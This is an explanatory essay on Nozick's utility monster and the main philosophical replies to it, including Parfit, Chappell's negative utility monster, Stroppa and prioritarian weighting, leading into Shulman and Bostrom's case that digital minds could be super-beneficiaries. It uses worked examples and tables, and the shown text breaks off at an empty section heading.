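# Nozick's utility monster and the moral claims of digital super-beneficiaries

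## What is the utility monster, and what did Nozick use it to show?

The utility monster is an imaginary being that gains far more well-being from any sacrifice by others than they lose. The American philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) as an objection to utilitarianism, the family of moral theories that judge acts by how much well-being they bring about. If such a being existed, a utilitarian who wanted the largest possible total well-being would apparently have to sacrifice everything to it, including people. Nozick spends only two sentences on the monster in the book, which is mainly a defence of a minimal state that does little more than protect people against force, theft and fraud.

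Philosophers mostly treated the utility monster as fiction, and some doubt that it is even possible. In 2020 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argued that minds running on computer hardware could really be like this. They called such beings super-beneficiaries, a politer name. Computer minds would also be easy to copy, so a vast number of them with ordinary well-being might outweigh humanity, just as a single being with enormous well-being might. The two cases raise slightly different problems.

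### The ideas behind the case

Total utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the largest sum of everyone's well-being. Well-being, which Nozick calls "utility", is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Finding the sum requires aggregation, which means adding up gains and losses across individuals, so that a big gain for one can outweigh a small loss to another. It also requires a common scale for comparing one being's gain with another's loss. Such comparisons are hard between two humans, and Nozick remarks in a footnote that they are far harder between species.

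Marginal utility is the extra well-being a being gets from one more unit of a resource. For humans it usually diminishes, so the first meal of the day does more good than the fifth. This is why utilitarians have often favoured fairly equal distributions, since moving a loaf from someone with plenty to someone hungry raises total well-being. But that argument for equality depends on how human appetites happen to work. (Prioritarians build some concern for the worse off into the theory itself by giving extra weight to benefits for them.) A utility monster would gain more from each resource than others lose by giving it up, so the same utilitarian reasoning would favour taking resources from them and giving them to the monster.

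### Two sentences in a discussion of animals

On page 41 Nozick writes that utilitarian theory is "embarrassed by the possibility of utility monsters", beings who get "enormously greater gains in utility from any sacrifice of others than these ...". He finds it unacceptable that the theory seems to require everyone to be sacrificed "in the monster's maw, in order to increase total utility".

Many later quotations have "sums of utility" where the Blackwell printing of the book has "gains in utility". "Gains" suits the argument better. Only the utility added by each further sacrifice counts, so the monster needn't start out happier than anyone else.

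The surrounding pages are about animals. Nozick asks whether it would be all right to snap one's fingers to some music, knowing that by a strange causal connection the snap would kill 10,000 contented cows. He thinks not, so animals count for something, and he wants to know how much. One position he considers has the label "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". On this view the happiness of all living beings goes into the sum, but nobody may use or sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. (Immanuel Kant held that persons are ends in themselves and never merely means.)

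Nozick describes a table to show utilitarians that they can't leave animals out. Each row is a policy, each column is an organism, and each cell holds the net happiness the policy would bring that organism. The utilitarian adds up each row and picks the policy with the largest sum. A cow's column counts as much as a person's, but the cow will affect the sums less if its capacity for happiness is smaller, which would make the numbers in its column lower.

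This procedure doesn't limit how high the numbers in one column can go, and a monster is a column with enormous entries. Nozick then considers the reverse case, in which humans are "utility devourers" toward animals, always gaining much more from an animal's death than the animal loses. The mixed position would let humans sacrifice animals almost without limit, and Nozick suspects that this puts animals too far below people. So in its original context, the monster helps to show that utilitarianism is inadequate *even for animals*. Nozick's main case against applying utilitarianism to people comes about ten pages earlier and doesn't mention monsters.

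### Dividing 100 units

A simple example shows how maximizing total well-being favors the monster. Suppose ten people and one monster share 100 units of some resource. Each person's well-being is the square root of their share, so 1 unit gives a well-being of 1, and 4 units give 2. (The square root is just a convenient way to represent diminishing returns.) The monster's well-being rises by 1 with every unit, no matter how many it already has.

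Equal shares give everyone about 9.1 units, for a total well-being of about 39. The total rises whenever units move to someone who gets more out of them. A person with share x gains at a rate of 1/(2√x), while the monster always gains at a rate of 1. Moving units to the monster therefore raises the total until 1/(2√x) = 1, when each person has 0.25 units. The monster then has 97.5 units and total well-being is 102.5, but each person's well-being has fallen from about 3 to 0.5.

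| Who competes with the ten people | Each person's share | The competitor's share | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monster gaining 1 per unit, equal shares | 9.09 | 9.09 | 39.2 |
| The same monster, largest total | 0.25 | 97.5 | 102.5 |
| Monster gaining 10 per unit, largest total | 0.0025 | 99.975 | 1,000.25 |
| Monster that tires (10 times the square root), largest total | 0.91 | 90.9 | 104.9 |
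| 100 more ordinary people, largest total | 0.91 | 90.9 between them | 104.9 |

The monster in the fourth row has diminishing returns, just as people do. It still takes about 91 units, because it gains ten times as much as a person would from any given share. So the result can be very lopsided even when the monster's gains diminish. High efficiency doesn't always produce a lopsided result, though. A monster that gains 10 per unit but nothing after the first 5 units takes 5 and leaves 95 for everyone else. And a monster whose gains never diminish, but are only 0.1 per unit, gets nothing from a stock of 100, since ten people with 10 units each would still gain more than 0.1 from their next unit.

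Satiation matters most when the stock grows. Suppose it rises from 100 units to 10,000. With the tireless monster from the second row, each person still gets 0.25 units, and every new unit goes to the monster. With the monster that tires, each person's share rises a hundredfold, to about 91 units. These people would still be poor compared with the monster, but they might not mind very much.

Nozick's own monster is more extreme than any of these. It gains enormously more from *any* sacrifice than the victim loses, even if the sacrifice is a person's last crumb or their life. In the square-root model, the last crumb is so valuable to its owner that the monster always leaves one behind. The monster would consume everybody only if it were hugely efficient and stayed that way however much it had already consumed.

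The last row of the table has exactly the same numbers as the row above. A hundred ordinary people who split y units equally have a combined well-being of 100 × √(y/100), or 10√y, which is the tiring monster's formula. Replacing the monster with a hundred ordinary people therefore leaves the total well-being unchanged. Yet the ten other people, who get 0.91 units each in both cases, seem to be victims of something monstrous when a single creature takes the other 91 units, and seem to have received a fair share when 110 people divide the 100 units equally.

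If the hundred don't exist yet, there is also the question of whether anyone should create them. In the paragraph after the monster passage, Nozick notes that maximizing total happiness means adding people as long as their own happiness outweighs the happiness others lose because of them. The hundred meet that condition. Without them, the ten could have 10 units each, but total happiness would be only about 32.

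### Several complaints in one story

There are at least three explanations of why feeding the monster is supposed to be wrong, and they lead to different conclusions when the details of the story change.

Even if nobody forces the ten people to give anything up, they can ask what they ought to do with their own belongings. Utilitarianism implies that each should give the monster nearly everything, which leads to the objection that the theory demands too much. The objection also arises without a monster, because a well-off person in a world with many poor people faces a milder version of the same demand.

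Now suppose the ten refuse, and an official seizes their goods or drags them to the monster. The complaint is then that the official violates their rights. An introduction to Nozick from Essential Scholars (2022) reads the case this way, as a reminder that utilitarians have no room for the inviolability of persons, and this reading fits the chapter the passage comes from. But this complaint can also be made without a monster. Nozick's standard example is an official who punishes an innocent man to calm a murderous mob.

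Finally, suppose the 100 units belong to nobody, and a stranger who wants none of them has to divide them. Nobody's rights are at stake, and the stranger gives up nothing. Many people will still feel that giving one being 97.5 units and ten others a quarter of a unit each is a bad division. This complaint, that one individual's well-being outweighs everybody else's combined, is the one specific to the monster. It fades when a crowd of ordinary people replaces the monster, but the complaints about demands and rights remain, so a utilitarian who answers only one of the three hasn't fully answered Nozick.

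### Nozick's alternative: side constraints

Nozick's own remedy is the side constraint, a limit on how others may be treated that holds even when breaking it would do more good. He distinguishes this from trying to minimize the total number of rights violations, which he calls a "utilitarianism of rights". Someone with that goal would still punish the innocent man if doing so prevented enough violations by the mob. Under a side constraint, the official may pursue any goal, but only by means that leave the innocent man alone.

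Nozick defends such limits by appealing to the separateness of persons. When people accept pain for the sake of a larger benefit, for example by going to the dentist, the person who suffers is also the person who gains. Nozick argues that society can't justify sacrificing some of its members for the larger benefit of others in the same way, because there is no "social entity" that undergoes the sacrifice and later enjoys the reward. The person sacrificed gets nothing back, and "his is the only life he has".

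Critics have pointed out that utilitarians don't need to assume that a social entity exists. *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, replies that a utilitarian can start from the general claim that it's rational to reduce net costs wherever they fall, and treat going to the dentist as the special case in which only one person is involved. To block this, Nozick has to hold that costs and benefits add up only *within* a life. Even then, he needs to get from "your loss isn't justified by my gain" to "whoever imposes that loss wrongs you", which the entry observes he doesn't mark as a separate step.

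An essay in the collection *Reading Nozick* (1981) makes a similar point from common sense. Most people believe it's better for ten people to receive a benefit than for one to receive it, and better for one person to benefit greatly than for another to benefit slightly. Those beliefs already compare gains across lives, and they are enough to start the utility monster argument, because the monster always benefits greatly and the others only slightly. The separateness of persons therefore looks more like a rival starting point to utilitarianism than a proof against it, and part of its appeal is that it rules out sacrificing people to the monster.

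Side constraints also apply only to some cases. They forbid the official to seize anyone's goods, but they don't determine how the stranger should divide 100 units that nobody owns. And Nozick declines to say whether the constraints are absolute or give way when the alternative is what he calls "catastrophic moral horror". If the monster would gain enough from resources, denying it them might count as such a horror.

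### Beings above humans

A few pages after introducing the utility monster, Nozick raises a doubt about his own view. He imagines a scale of beings with three moral statuses. Nobody may sacrifice a being of the highest status for anyone else's sake. Beings of the middle status may be sacrificed, but only for beings higher on the scale, and those of the lowest status may be sacrificed for their equals too. Most people would put animals at the bottom and humans at the top. Nozick asks what would then occupy the middle, and suggests that humans might ("Perhaps we occupy status 2!").

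Ordinary moral experience can't settle this, because humans have never met anything above them on such a scale. In every situation they have faced, they would have the same protections whether they ranked in the middle or at the top. The two theories differ only in cases involving what Nozick calls "superbeings". He imagines visitors from another planet who pass through all the human stages of moral development in childhood and then through fourteen more. The visitors report that, from their mature point of view, they may sacrifice humans for their own well-being, but they can't explain why in terms humans would understand.

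A superbeing's claim comes from its higher moral status, whereas a utility monster's gains count at the ordinary rate but are very large. Shulman and Bostrom call a being with superhuman moral status a super-patient. Nozick doesn't decide whether humans would have to give way to a superbeing. He looks for the trait that gives people their protection, and conjectures that it involves the ability to shape one's life by some overall plan and so give it meaning. He admits that this leaves many questions open, including what would follow if other beings had more of the trait, whatever it turns out to be.

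### Do people accept "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people"?

Psychologists have since tested Nozick's phrase as a hypothesis. In *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?*, Caviola, Kahane and colleagues (2020) reported ten studies with a total of 4,662 participants. In one study, 905 Americans read about a virus that would kill 100 individuals unless someone infected 10 healthy ones to find a vaccine. Depending on their group, participants read about humans, pandas, dogs, squirrels, chimpanzees or pigs. They rated the sacrifice from 1 (absolutely morally wrong) to 7 (absolutely morally right), and the average rating was 2.85 for humans and between 4.33 and 4.85 for the animals. When the victims were human, 65% answered that no number of lives saved could make the sacrifice right, compared with 25% when the victims were pigs.

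So people are much more willing to trade animals' lives off against one another, but they aren't straightforward utilitarians about animals. Caviola and colleagues call Nozick's phrase "a good first approximation" but argue that the constraint against harming a being weakens gradually as people value that being less.

People's judgments also depend on who benefits. In another of the studies, 142 people judged whether it was right to kill 10 individuals to save 100. About 51% approved of killing humans to save other humans, but only 4% approved of killing humans to save pigs. Approval of killing pigs was 80% when it saved other pigs and 86% when it saved humans. The researchers did not ask about killing humans to save something that ranks above them.

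The strength of these constraints doesn't depend only on how much the victim can feel. In a further study, participants found it more acceptable to kill 10 puppies to save 100 puppies than to do the same with patients in a persistent vegetative state, even though they were told that the puppies were extremely sensitive to happiness and pain and that the patients were permanently unable to feel either. A utilitarian could call that a bias toward one's own species, and Kahane and Caviola (2022) consider whether such findings should undermine trust in common intuitions about the moral status of animals. If they should, we may also need to question the intuition that no monster may eat humans.

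## Do the main replies to Nozick succeed?

A utilitarian can accept that the monster should get everything. Other utilitarians can deny that such a being is possible, or that any one life can go well enough to outweigh so many others. Prioritarians change the theory so that the monster's gains count for less. None of these replies relies on side constraints.

### Could the monster exist?

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, distinguishes cases that are merely technically impossible, for example because resources are too scarce, from deeply impossible cases, which would require a major change in the laws of nature or of human nature. He puts Nozick's monster among the deeply impossible ones. If several billion people lived on starvation rations so that the monster could have everything else, a small fraction of its resources would relieve a great deal of misery. This distribution could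 therefore maximize well-being only if the monster's life were millions of times as good as the life of anyone we know. Parfit asks readers to think of the luckiest person they know and then imagine a life a million times as much worth living. He thinks the gap would resemble the one between our lives at their best and the lives of barely conscious creatures such as oysters. If we can't imagine the monster's life even dimly, our judgment about the case carries little weight.

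Parfit adds that if we could imagine the monster, we might change our minds. It would seem god-like, and we might become less sure of our right to equality with it, just as we don't think the lower animals have a right to equality with us. He doesn't dismiss the case as impossible, because even a deep impossibility "may provide a partial test for our moral principles".

The figure of a million comes from the number of victims. A monster that only has to outweigh ten people might need a life a dozen times as good as theirs, which is not hard to imagine. The laws of human nature are also a poor guide to what is possible for a nonhuman being.

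Parfit can set Nozick's monster aside because he has his own version of it. He imagines a world, Z, with an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. If Z is large enough, it contains more total well-being than a world of ten billion people with excellent lives, so total utilitarianism ranks it higher. Parfit calls this the Repugnant Conclusion, and he describes Z as "another Utility Monster" whose extra well-being comes from more lives rather than from one better life. He thinks Z is easier to imagine than Nozick's monster, since we know what a drab life is like and only have to suppose that very many people live one.

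Stroppa (2024), in *The Monstrous Conclusion*, doubts that the two cases differ this much. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng had already argued that we can't imagine such enormous numbers of people either. The usual answer is that we don't need to imagine them, because we can grasp that *no* number of drab lives would be enough. Stroppa replies that we can grasp just as well that no amount of happiness for the monster would be enough. He sees no clear reason why the laws of nature should limit how well a life can go. The monster's life could even be fairly mundane, if it lasted long enough and extra time never lost its value.

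The parallel seems right, but it could count against both cases. Someone may feel sure that no amount would be enough precisely because all amounts beyond a certain point look the same to them.

A utility monster could arise without anyone having an unimaginably good life. *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age* (Briggs and Nolan) examines the "multiple occupancy" theory of personal identity, on which a person who will later split in two was two people sharing a body all along. If a thousand future people share one body today, a utilitarian who counts each of them has to count that body's pleasant afternoon a thousand times.

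### Is there a limit to how well a life can go?

Even if strange beings are possible, well-being may be bounded, so that giving the monster more resources eventually stops benefiting it. Chappell (2021) defends a reply of this kind in *Negative Utility Monsters*. He sets aside the complaints about demands and rights and considers only the complaint that one individual could outweigh everyone else. He finds it plausible that nobody who starts from a neutral level of well-being could gain enough to outweigh great harm to a great many people.

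One way around the limit would be to spread the benefits over time, so that each sacrifice gives the monster another century of excellent life. Chappell doubts that the value of those centuries would add up. If a hundred more good years, with no decline from aging, were twice as good for you as fifty, then a coin toss between a hundred such years and instant death would be as good for you as fifty for certain. Yet taking the coin toss seems irrational. Chappell suggests that much of what makes a life go well is completing certain core projects, that a normal lifespan is long enough for those, and that further years add only a little.

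This supports the claim that extra years have diminishing value, but not the stronger claim that their total value has a limit. If n extra years were worth √n, fifty years would be worth about 7.1 and the coin toss only 5. You would be right to refuse the toss, but the value of a long enough life could still exceed any given figure. The argument also assumes that a gamble is worth the average value of its outcomes to the person who takes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025), philosophers widely adopt this assumption but some reject it. Without it, you could refuse the toss out of caution even if a hundred years were twice as good as fifty. It is also a fact about humans, and not necessarily about digital beings, that their core projects fit into eighty years or so.

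Stroppa is also unconvinced that anyone has established a limit on well-being. He recommends testing moral theories on the assumption that there is none, because a theory that can handle unlimited well-being can handle limited well-being too.

Suppose there is a limit anyway. It restricts how many people a utilitarian would sacrifice, but it doesn't forbid sacrifice. Say everyone is at 100, a victim falls to 0, and no life can rise above 1,000. The monster can gain at most 900. Sacrificing ten people costs 1,000, so a utilitarian won't do it, but sacrificing eight costs only 800. Even the ten aren't entirely safe, since a utilitarian would push each of them down to 20 if that took the monster all the way to 1,000. (And a limit on each life is no limit on the number of lives.)

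### A monster in agony

Chappell accepts Parfit's view that there is no plausible cap on how bad suffering can be in total. This allows him to construct a negative version of Nozick's monster, which he calls the Negative Utility Monster (NUM). If a being lives long enough, cannot be killed and is in agony at every moment, its well-being can be as far below zero as you like.

Suppose a large pile of resources belongs to nobody, and anything in it that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare NUM a year of torture. A utilitarian would give the whole pile to NUM. Chappell thinks this is very plausibly correct, and it's hard to disagree. If it is correct, it can't be absurd in general for one individual's interests to outweigh everyone else's.

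Chappell then considers taking resources from people who already have them and may die without them. To exclude future generations from the case, he stipulates that humanity is about to end, so people must choose between enjoying a few last years and dying early to relieve NUM. He concedes that the case for sacrifice is much less obvious here, but he thinks a utilitarian can defend it without embarrassment. He asks why NUM should stay in agony just because other people happened to have the resources first.

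Chappell offers two explanations of why Nozick's monster seems so different from the negative utility monster (NUM). Perhaps we can't really imagine unlimited happiness, so we picture a comfortable creature becoming slightly more comfortable while everybody else dies. That would be terrible on utilitarian grounds too, and our only mistake would be thinking we had imagined Nozick's monster. For readers who insist they can imagine it, Chappell suggests that the intuition is prioritarian, since NUM is the worst-off being in existence while Nozick's monster is doing fine. If so, Nozick's objection survives only as a familiar disagreement about how much extra weight the worse off should get.

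Another case is harder to fit into either explanation. NUM is at −220 and nine other individuals are at −200. Each of ten units of a resource would give 2 points of relief to NUM or 1 point to anyone else. Giving NUM all ten brings everybody to −200, a total improvement of 20. Sharing them equally leaves NUM at −218 and the others at −199, an improvement of 11. Utilitarians and prioritarians should both give everything to NUM, but some people would rather share. Chappell replies that identical treatment is fair only when people have identical needs, and he expects the intuition in favor of sharing to be tentative at best. He may be right, but anyone who has that intuition seems to care about *how many* individuals get something, which is what made Nozick's case distinctive.

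### Giving more weight to the worse off

Whether prioritarians can deal with Nozick's monster depends on how much weight they give to the worse off. A prioritarian adds up g(w) rather than w, where w is each individual's well-being and g is a function that always rises but rises more and more slowly (it is strictly increasing and strictly concave). The function g turns well-being into moral value, unlike the square root in the earlier example, which turned resources into well-being.

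Suppose ten people and a monster all start at 100, and the sacrifice lowers each of the ten to 0. The table gives the level the monster must reach before the sacrifice makes the outcome better.

| Moral value of a life at w | Total loss for the ten | The monster must rise above |
|---|---|---|
| w (utilitarianism) | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| √w | 100 | 12,100 |
| Natural logarithm of (w + 1) | 46.2 | about 11 billion trillion |
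| w/(w + 100) | 5 | no level is enough |
| w/(w + 100,000) | 0.00999 | about 1,111 |

With the square root, each of the ten victims falls from a value of 10 to 0, so the monster must rise from 10 to more than 110, which requires a welfare level above 12,100. With the logarithm, the required level is absurdly high but still finite. With w/(w + 100), everyone starts at 0.5 and the ten victims lose 5 between them. The function never reaches 1, so the monster always gains less than 0.5. Concavity alone only raises the welfare the monster needs to justify the sacrifice. To rule out the sacrifice however high the monster's welfare, g must have an upper limit.

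But a limit doesn't guarantee that these ten people are safe. The function w/(w + 100,000) never reaches 1 either, but it is almost a straight line at ordinary levels of well-being, so it protects the ten little better than utilitarianism does. A group of people with a well-being of 100 each would need at least a thousand members to be protected from the monster.

The arithmetic here is very similar to that of bounded well-being, and the philosopher John Broome has questioned whether prioritarianism is distinct from utilitarianism. If we relabel g(w) as "well-being", the two sums are the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that we need a measure of well-being that is plausible in its own right before we decide how much well-being matters morally. The difference would be important to the monster. If well-being is bounded, the monster eventually has almost nothing left to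 gain, whereas if only moral value is bounded, it can go on gaining enormously even though those gains hardly matter morally.

### A world with only the monster in it

Stroppa's main argument for bounded moral value appeals to the Monstrous Conclusion, the claim that for any population, there is a better one consisting of a single individual. If this is true, a world containing only one sufficiently happy Monster would be better than a world of a hundred billion people, however good their lives are. No one has to be harmed to bring the Monster's world about, and a world of one contains no inequality, so the objection to the Monstrous Conclusion can't rest on harm or inequality.

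Most standard theories imply the Monstrous Conclusion. Total utilitarianism implies it if the Monster has more well-being than the hundred billion people combined. Theories that rank populations by average well-being imply it if the Monster is above the average, so one person at 101 is better than a hundred billion at 100. Theories that combine totals and averages also imply it, because the Monster can have both a higher total and a higher average. Critical-level theories count an extra life as an improvement only if it is good enough, but they don't limit how much a very good life can add. Stroppa argues that even person-affecting views imply the conclusion, since the Monster could be one of the original people. Prioritarian theories that add up the square roots of people's well-being imply it too, although the Monster has to be happier than total utilitarianism requires.

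Stroppa's alternative is Asymptotic Prioritarianism, on which the moral value of a life can approach some upper limit but never reach it. One example is the function w/(w + 100), where w is the person's well-being. On this function, two lives at well-being 100 are together better than the life of any single being, however happy, which seems too strong. With w/(w + 100,000), it would take 1,001 such lives to guarantee the same result. Someone has to choose how high the limit is relative to the value of a life at 100, and it isn't clear what would make one choice correct.

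The limit also makes the Repugnant Conclusion worse if we add up the value of all the lives. A utilitarian needs more than a hundred lives at 1 to outweigh one life at 100. If a life at welfare w has value w/(w + 100), 51 are enough. Stroppa therefore thinks it more promising to combine the limit with a critical level, or with a theory on which additional lives have diminishing value too. Those theories have well-known problems, and he doesn't endorse any of the combinations.

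### What an upper limit costs

Asymptotic Prioritarianism implies what Stroppa calls the Absolute Priority Condition: for any benefit to any person, there is some level of well-being so high that no benefit to a being at that level could matter as much. Suppose a being with well-being w contributes w/(w + 100) to the value of the outcome. Raising one person from 100 to 101 then adds 1/402. A being at 40,100 is already only 1/402 below the limit, so any further gain to it adds less than that. It is therefore better to give the person that one unit than to make the being a trillion times happier.

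Stroppa argues that prioritarians are already committed to something almost as bad as absolute priority. Suppose 100 units for one person matter more than 101 units for somebody who is far better off. The same should be true of that second person and a third who is far better off again, and so on up the scale. After 1,389 steps, the factor of 1.01 compounds to more than a million, so 100 units for the person at the bottom matter more than 100 million units for the being at the top. Stroppa calls this the Trade-off Condition. It still allows a benefit larger than 100 million units to that same being to matter more than the 100 units at the bottom, whereas absolute priority allows no benefit to do so, however large.

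There isn't a much more plausible way to avoid the Monstrous Conclusion. Suppose some population is so good that no Monster is better, but its members all start out miserable, so that at first some Monster *is* better. Their lives improve in tiny steps, and the Monster becomes vastly happier at every step. Once their lives are as good as in the original population, the Monster is no longer better. So at some step, a tiny improvement for an ordinary person must have mattered at least as much as a vast improvement for the Monster.

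To make absolute priority sound less extreme, Stroppa asks whether we need to know how much better off Scrooge McDuck could become before we give a meal to a hungry child. We probably don't. But because McDuck is very rich, we naturally assume that another meal would do him almost no good, which looks like the failure of imagination that Chappell suspects in Nozick's readers. If the meal would do McDuck a trillion times more good than it would do the child, the answer is less obvious. Stroppa himself has "deep reservations" about whether prioritarians can explain such trade-offs away.

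### The priority monster

Prioritarians also face a monster objection. Chappell credits Theron Pummer with the "Priority Monster", a being so much worse off than everyone else that its slightest relief would justify great harm to all of them. In a comment on Chappell's blog post *Num Nums* (2021), Philip Swenson describes a similar creature, more miserable than any of us, that would need almost all our resources to become slightly less miserable. A utilitarian would not give it those resources because, unlike NUM, it gains very little from each one.

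A function that stops Nozick's happy monster can make the problem of a miserable one worse. One example is g(w) = −e^(−w/100), which has an upper limit of 0. Under this function, no gain to a happy monster could outweigh the loss to the ten people if they fell from 100 to 0. But raising a miserable being from −1,000 to −999 would outweigh taking 346 people from 100 to 0.

The trouble is worse for theories that give the worst off absolute priority. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one pill can either cure thousands of people of a serious chronic condition or stop one man's headaches from becoming slightly more severe. He has the same condition, and his headaches make him slightly worse off than the others, so these theories imply that he should get the pill.

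A prioritarian can avoid these results by letting the extra weight level off as welfare falls, so that a unit of relief for the most miserable being counts for, say, at most ten times as much as a unit for someone at 100. But then a being in far worse agony gets almost no priority over one in agony, and many prioritarians would want priority most in such cases.

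## Why might digital minds benefit far more than humans from the same resources?

Several replies to Nozick rely on facts about humans: we tire of pleasures, and we finish our main projects in about eighty years. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (draft 2020, published 2021), Shulman and Bostrom point out that neither has to be true of a mind that runs on a computer. They list nine ways in which such minds, individually or as a population, could get far more well-being than humans do from the same resources. Several of the nine don't require any single life to be much better than a human one, so they don't depend on the kind of monster that Parfit called deeply impossible.

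The argument depends on digital minds having well-being. If they have none, they gain nothing from any resource and have no moral claim to any. Shulman and Bostrom assume, without trying to prove, that suitably built AI could be conscious. They add that on some accounts a being can have moral status without consciousness, so an AI with its own goals might matter morally even if it felt nothing.

### Super-beneficiaries and super-patients

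Shulman and Bostrom avoid the word "monster" because they consider it pejorative and possibly offensive to beings with unusually great needs or extraordinarily good lives. They use "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. A super-patient, by contrast, has claims based on its superhuman moral status.

Suppose a human and a digital mind both have a headache, and there is only one painkiller. If the digital mind's headache hurts ten times as much, the digital mind has the stronger claim to the pill because it would gain more from it, as a super-beneficiary would. If the headaches hurt equally but the digital mind's counts morally for ten times as much, the digital mind is a super-patient.

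The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks super-patients, beings with higher moral status than humans, are possible. On Kagan's view, the weight of an interest depends on the moral status of whoever has it, and status comes in degrees that depend on psychological capacities. A machine could have those capacities to a superhuman degree, and its claims could then outweigh ours, as those of Nozick's utility monster do. Other philosophers hold that humans already have "full moral status", which nothing can exceed. Shulman and Bostrom mostly avoid this dispute because they need to assume only that a digital mind's status could at least equal a human's.

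### Many minds and cheap minds

The first path is reproduction, since anyone with spare hardware can copy software exactly and almost at once, and the copy of an adult mind is an adult from the start. A digital population could grow in a few years as much as a human population grows in centuries. Even if each copy were no happier than an ordinary person, their combined claims would be enormous. Owners might also delete older minds as soon as better ones came out, so a mature mind that could have lived for centuries might exist for only an afternoon. If dying young is a great loss, such minds would have an especially strong claim to more time.

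The second path is a low cost of living. Hardware may become much cheaper than feeding and housing a human body, and a virtual house costs less than a real one. As an illustration, Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, giving 120 months of life instead of one. Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, complains that the paper offers hardly any evidence that digital subsistence will be cheaper, apart from the falling price of hardware.

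Low costs alone can produce something very like Nozick's monster. In the earlier example with 100 units, a person with x units had a well-being of √x, and the monster with diminishing returns had 10√x. Since 10√x equals √(100x), that monster is equivalent to a being with human appetites for whom everything costs a hundredth as much. The monster took a hundred times a person's share, and a being with a 120-fold cost advantage would take 120 times a person's share.

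Satiation would again change the result, because an efficient digital mind that needs only a fixed amount of resources would take 1/120 of what a human needs and leave the rest.

### Fast minds

Computer chips switch millions of times faster than neurons fire. Shulman and Bostrom think humanlike digital minds could run thousands, perhaps millions, of times faster than human ones. A mind running a thousand times faster would live through a thousand subjective years in one calendar year.

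Running a mind faster takes more hardware, so we shouldn't multiply the 120 by a thousand. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that doubling a mind's speed would take close to twice the hardware, up to speeds well beyond the human one. The table shows what the energy in their example supports if energy use also rises in proportion to speed.

| Who gets the energy | Calendar time | Months of life for each | Total months of life |
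|---|---|---|---|
| One human | 1 month | 1 | 1 |
| Ten digital minds at human speed | 12 months | 12 | 120 |
| One digital mind at human speed | 120 months | 120 | 120 |
| One digital mind at 120 times human speed | 1 month | 120 | 120 |

Speed doesn't increase the total benefit, but it lets a single mind keep benefiting from more resources. A digital mind could buy an extra thousand subjective years of life this year, which no billionaire can do, and each year would cost about the same until the hardware neared its limits. Such a mind resembles the tireless monster, whose gains never diminish. The extra years also go to a mind that already exists, so they matter even to people who see no value in creating new happy beings.

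All of this treats subjective time as the right measure of well-being, which Mogensen (2025) disputes in *Welfare and Felt Duration*. Mogensen asks whether a pain is worse because it *feels* longer, if its intensity and clock duration stay the same. To answer this, he examines what the feeling of duration consists in. On one theory, time seems to slow down, as people report after car crashes, when our thoughts race compared with events around us. But a pain doesn't seem worse merely because we had more thoughts per second while it lasted.

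On another theory, what matters is how many moments of perception a mind has per second. Having more of them could make a pain worse if tiny, unnoticeable gaps of unconsciousness separate the moments, because a faster mind would have shorter gaps and so spend more of each second in pain. But if each moment lasts x milliseconds and each gap lasts y, closing the gaps makes the pain worse by a factor of at most 1 + y/x. If the gaps are as long as the moments, the pain at most doubles, which is far less than a millionfold increase.

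The strongest intuition for measuring experiences by subjective time comes from simulations. Suppose probes record all of a woman's brain activity from birth to death, and computers later replay the recording, once over several decades and once in under an hour. If the replays are conscious, they contain the same experiences in the same order, so it seems that both lives must feel equally good. Mogensen replies that to call the two lives indistinguishable, we have to match moments in one with moments in the other. Matching them by the clock favors clock time, and matching them by how much time the subject feels has passed favors subjective time. Allowing any matching would imply that a steady pain lasting two seconds is no worse than the same pain lasting one.

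A defender of subjective time could match the moments by steps of computation instead, because an ordinary brain goes through twice as many steps in two seconds of pain as in one. Mogensen replies that abstract models of computation leave time out, so they can't be complete models of a mind. That may be right, but it doesn't show that the missing part affects how good a life is. It seems fair to treat the paper as a challenge, which is how Mogensen presents it.

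Measuring pleasure by clock time wouldn't clearly strengthen humans' claim to resources. The fast mind in the last row of the table would get only one month of pleasure, the same as the human, but its owner could then slow it down to save energy. If energy use falls in proportion to speed, a blissful mind running at a hundredth of human speed would get as much pleasure per clock hour as it would at human speed, while using a hundredth of the energy. This strange result might be a reason to doubt that clock time is the right measure.

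### Better lives

Three more paths concern how good a life can be. Appetite limits how much we enjoy food, boredom sets in, and not everybody can have high status. Designers could leave these limits out of a digital mind, so that it spent far more of its time in the pleasant part of the human range. Shulman and Bostrom call this hedonic skew. Mathers worries that a mind that never tired of a pleasure might do nothing but repeat it forever. Hedonists, who think well-being is just pleasure minus pain, could accept such a life, but anyone who thinks a good life needs a balance of different goods would consider it a poor one.

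Hedonic range is the more speculative idea that digital minds could feel pleasures beyond anything a human brain can produce. Shulman and Bostrom offer an evolutionary argument. An animal that stays in a fire for a few seconds can lose all its chances of reproducing, whereas no single meal or mating gains it nearly as much. Evolution therefore had more reason to make pains intense than to make pleasures intense, and an engineer could build pleasures as strong as the worst torments. (An engineer could also build worse torments, which would give us something like Chappell's monster in agony.)

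Mathers doubts that the greatest possible pleasure can differ between minds, because it is so hard to say what would make one mind's pleasure more intense than another's. A commenter on the post suggests starting with two identical brains and changing one step by step, for example by making its pain neurons less sensitive, so that we could say which brain feels more pain. The commenter concedes that there may be no fact about *how much* more, which a utilitarian would need to know.

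Objective-list theories hold that goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement improve a person's life regardless of how the person feels about them. Digital minds could have more of these goods too. They might keep up more and deeper friendships than we can, or pursue vast projects without losing motivation. Shulman and Bostrom cite an account on which the best achievements involve plans with many layers of sub-plans, and a machine could add layers more or less indefinitely. Shulman and Bostrom are less sure what superhuman flourishing would be, if flourishing means exercising the capacities characteristic of one's kind.

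### Cheap preferences and strong preferences

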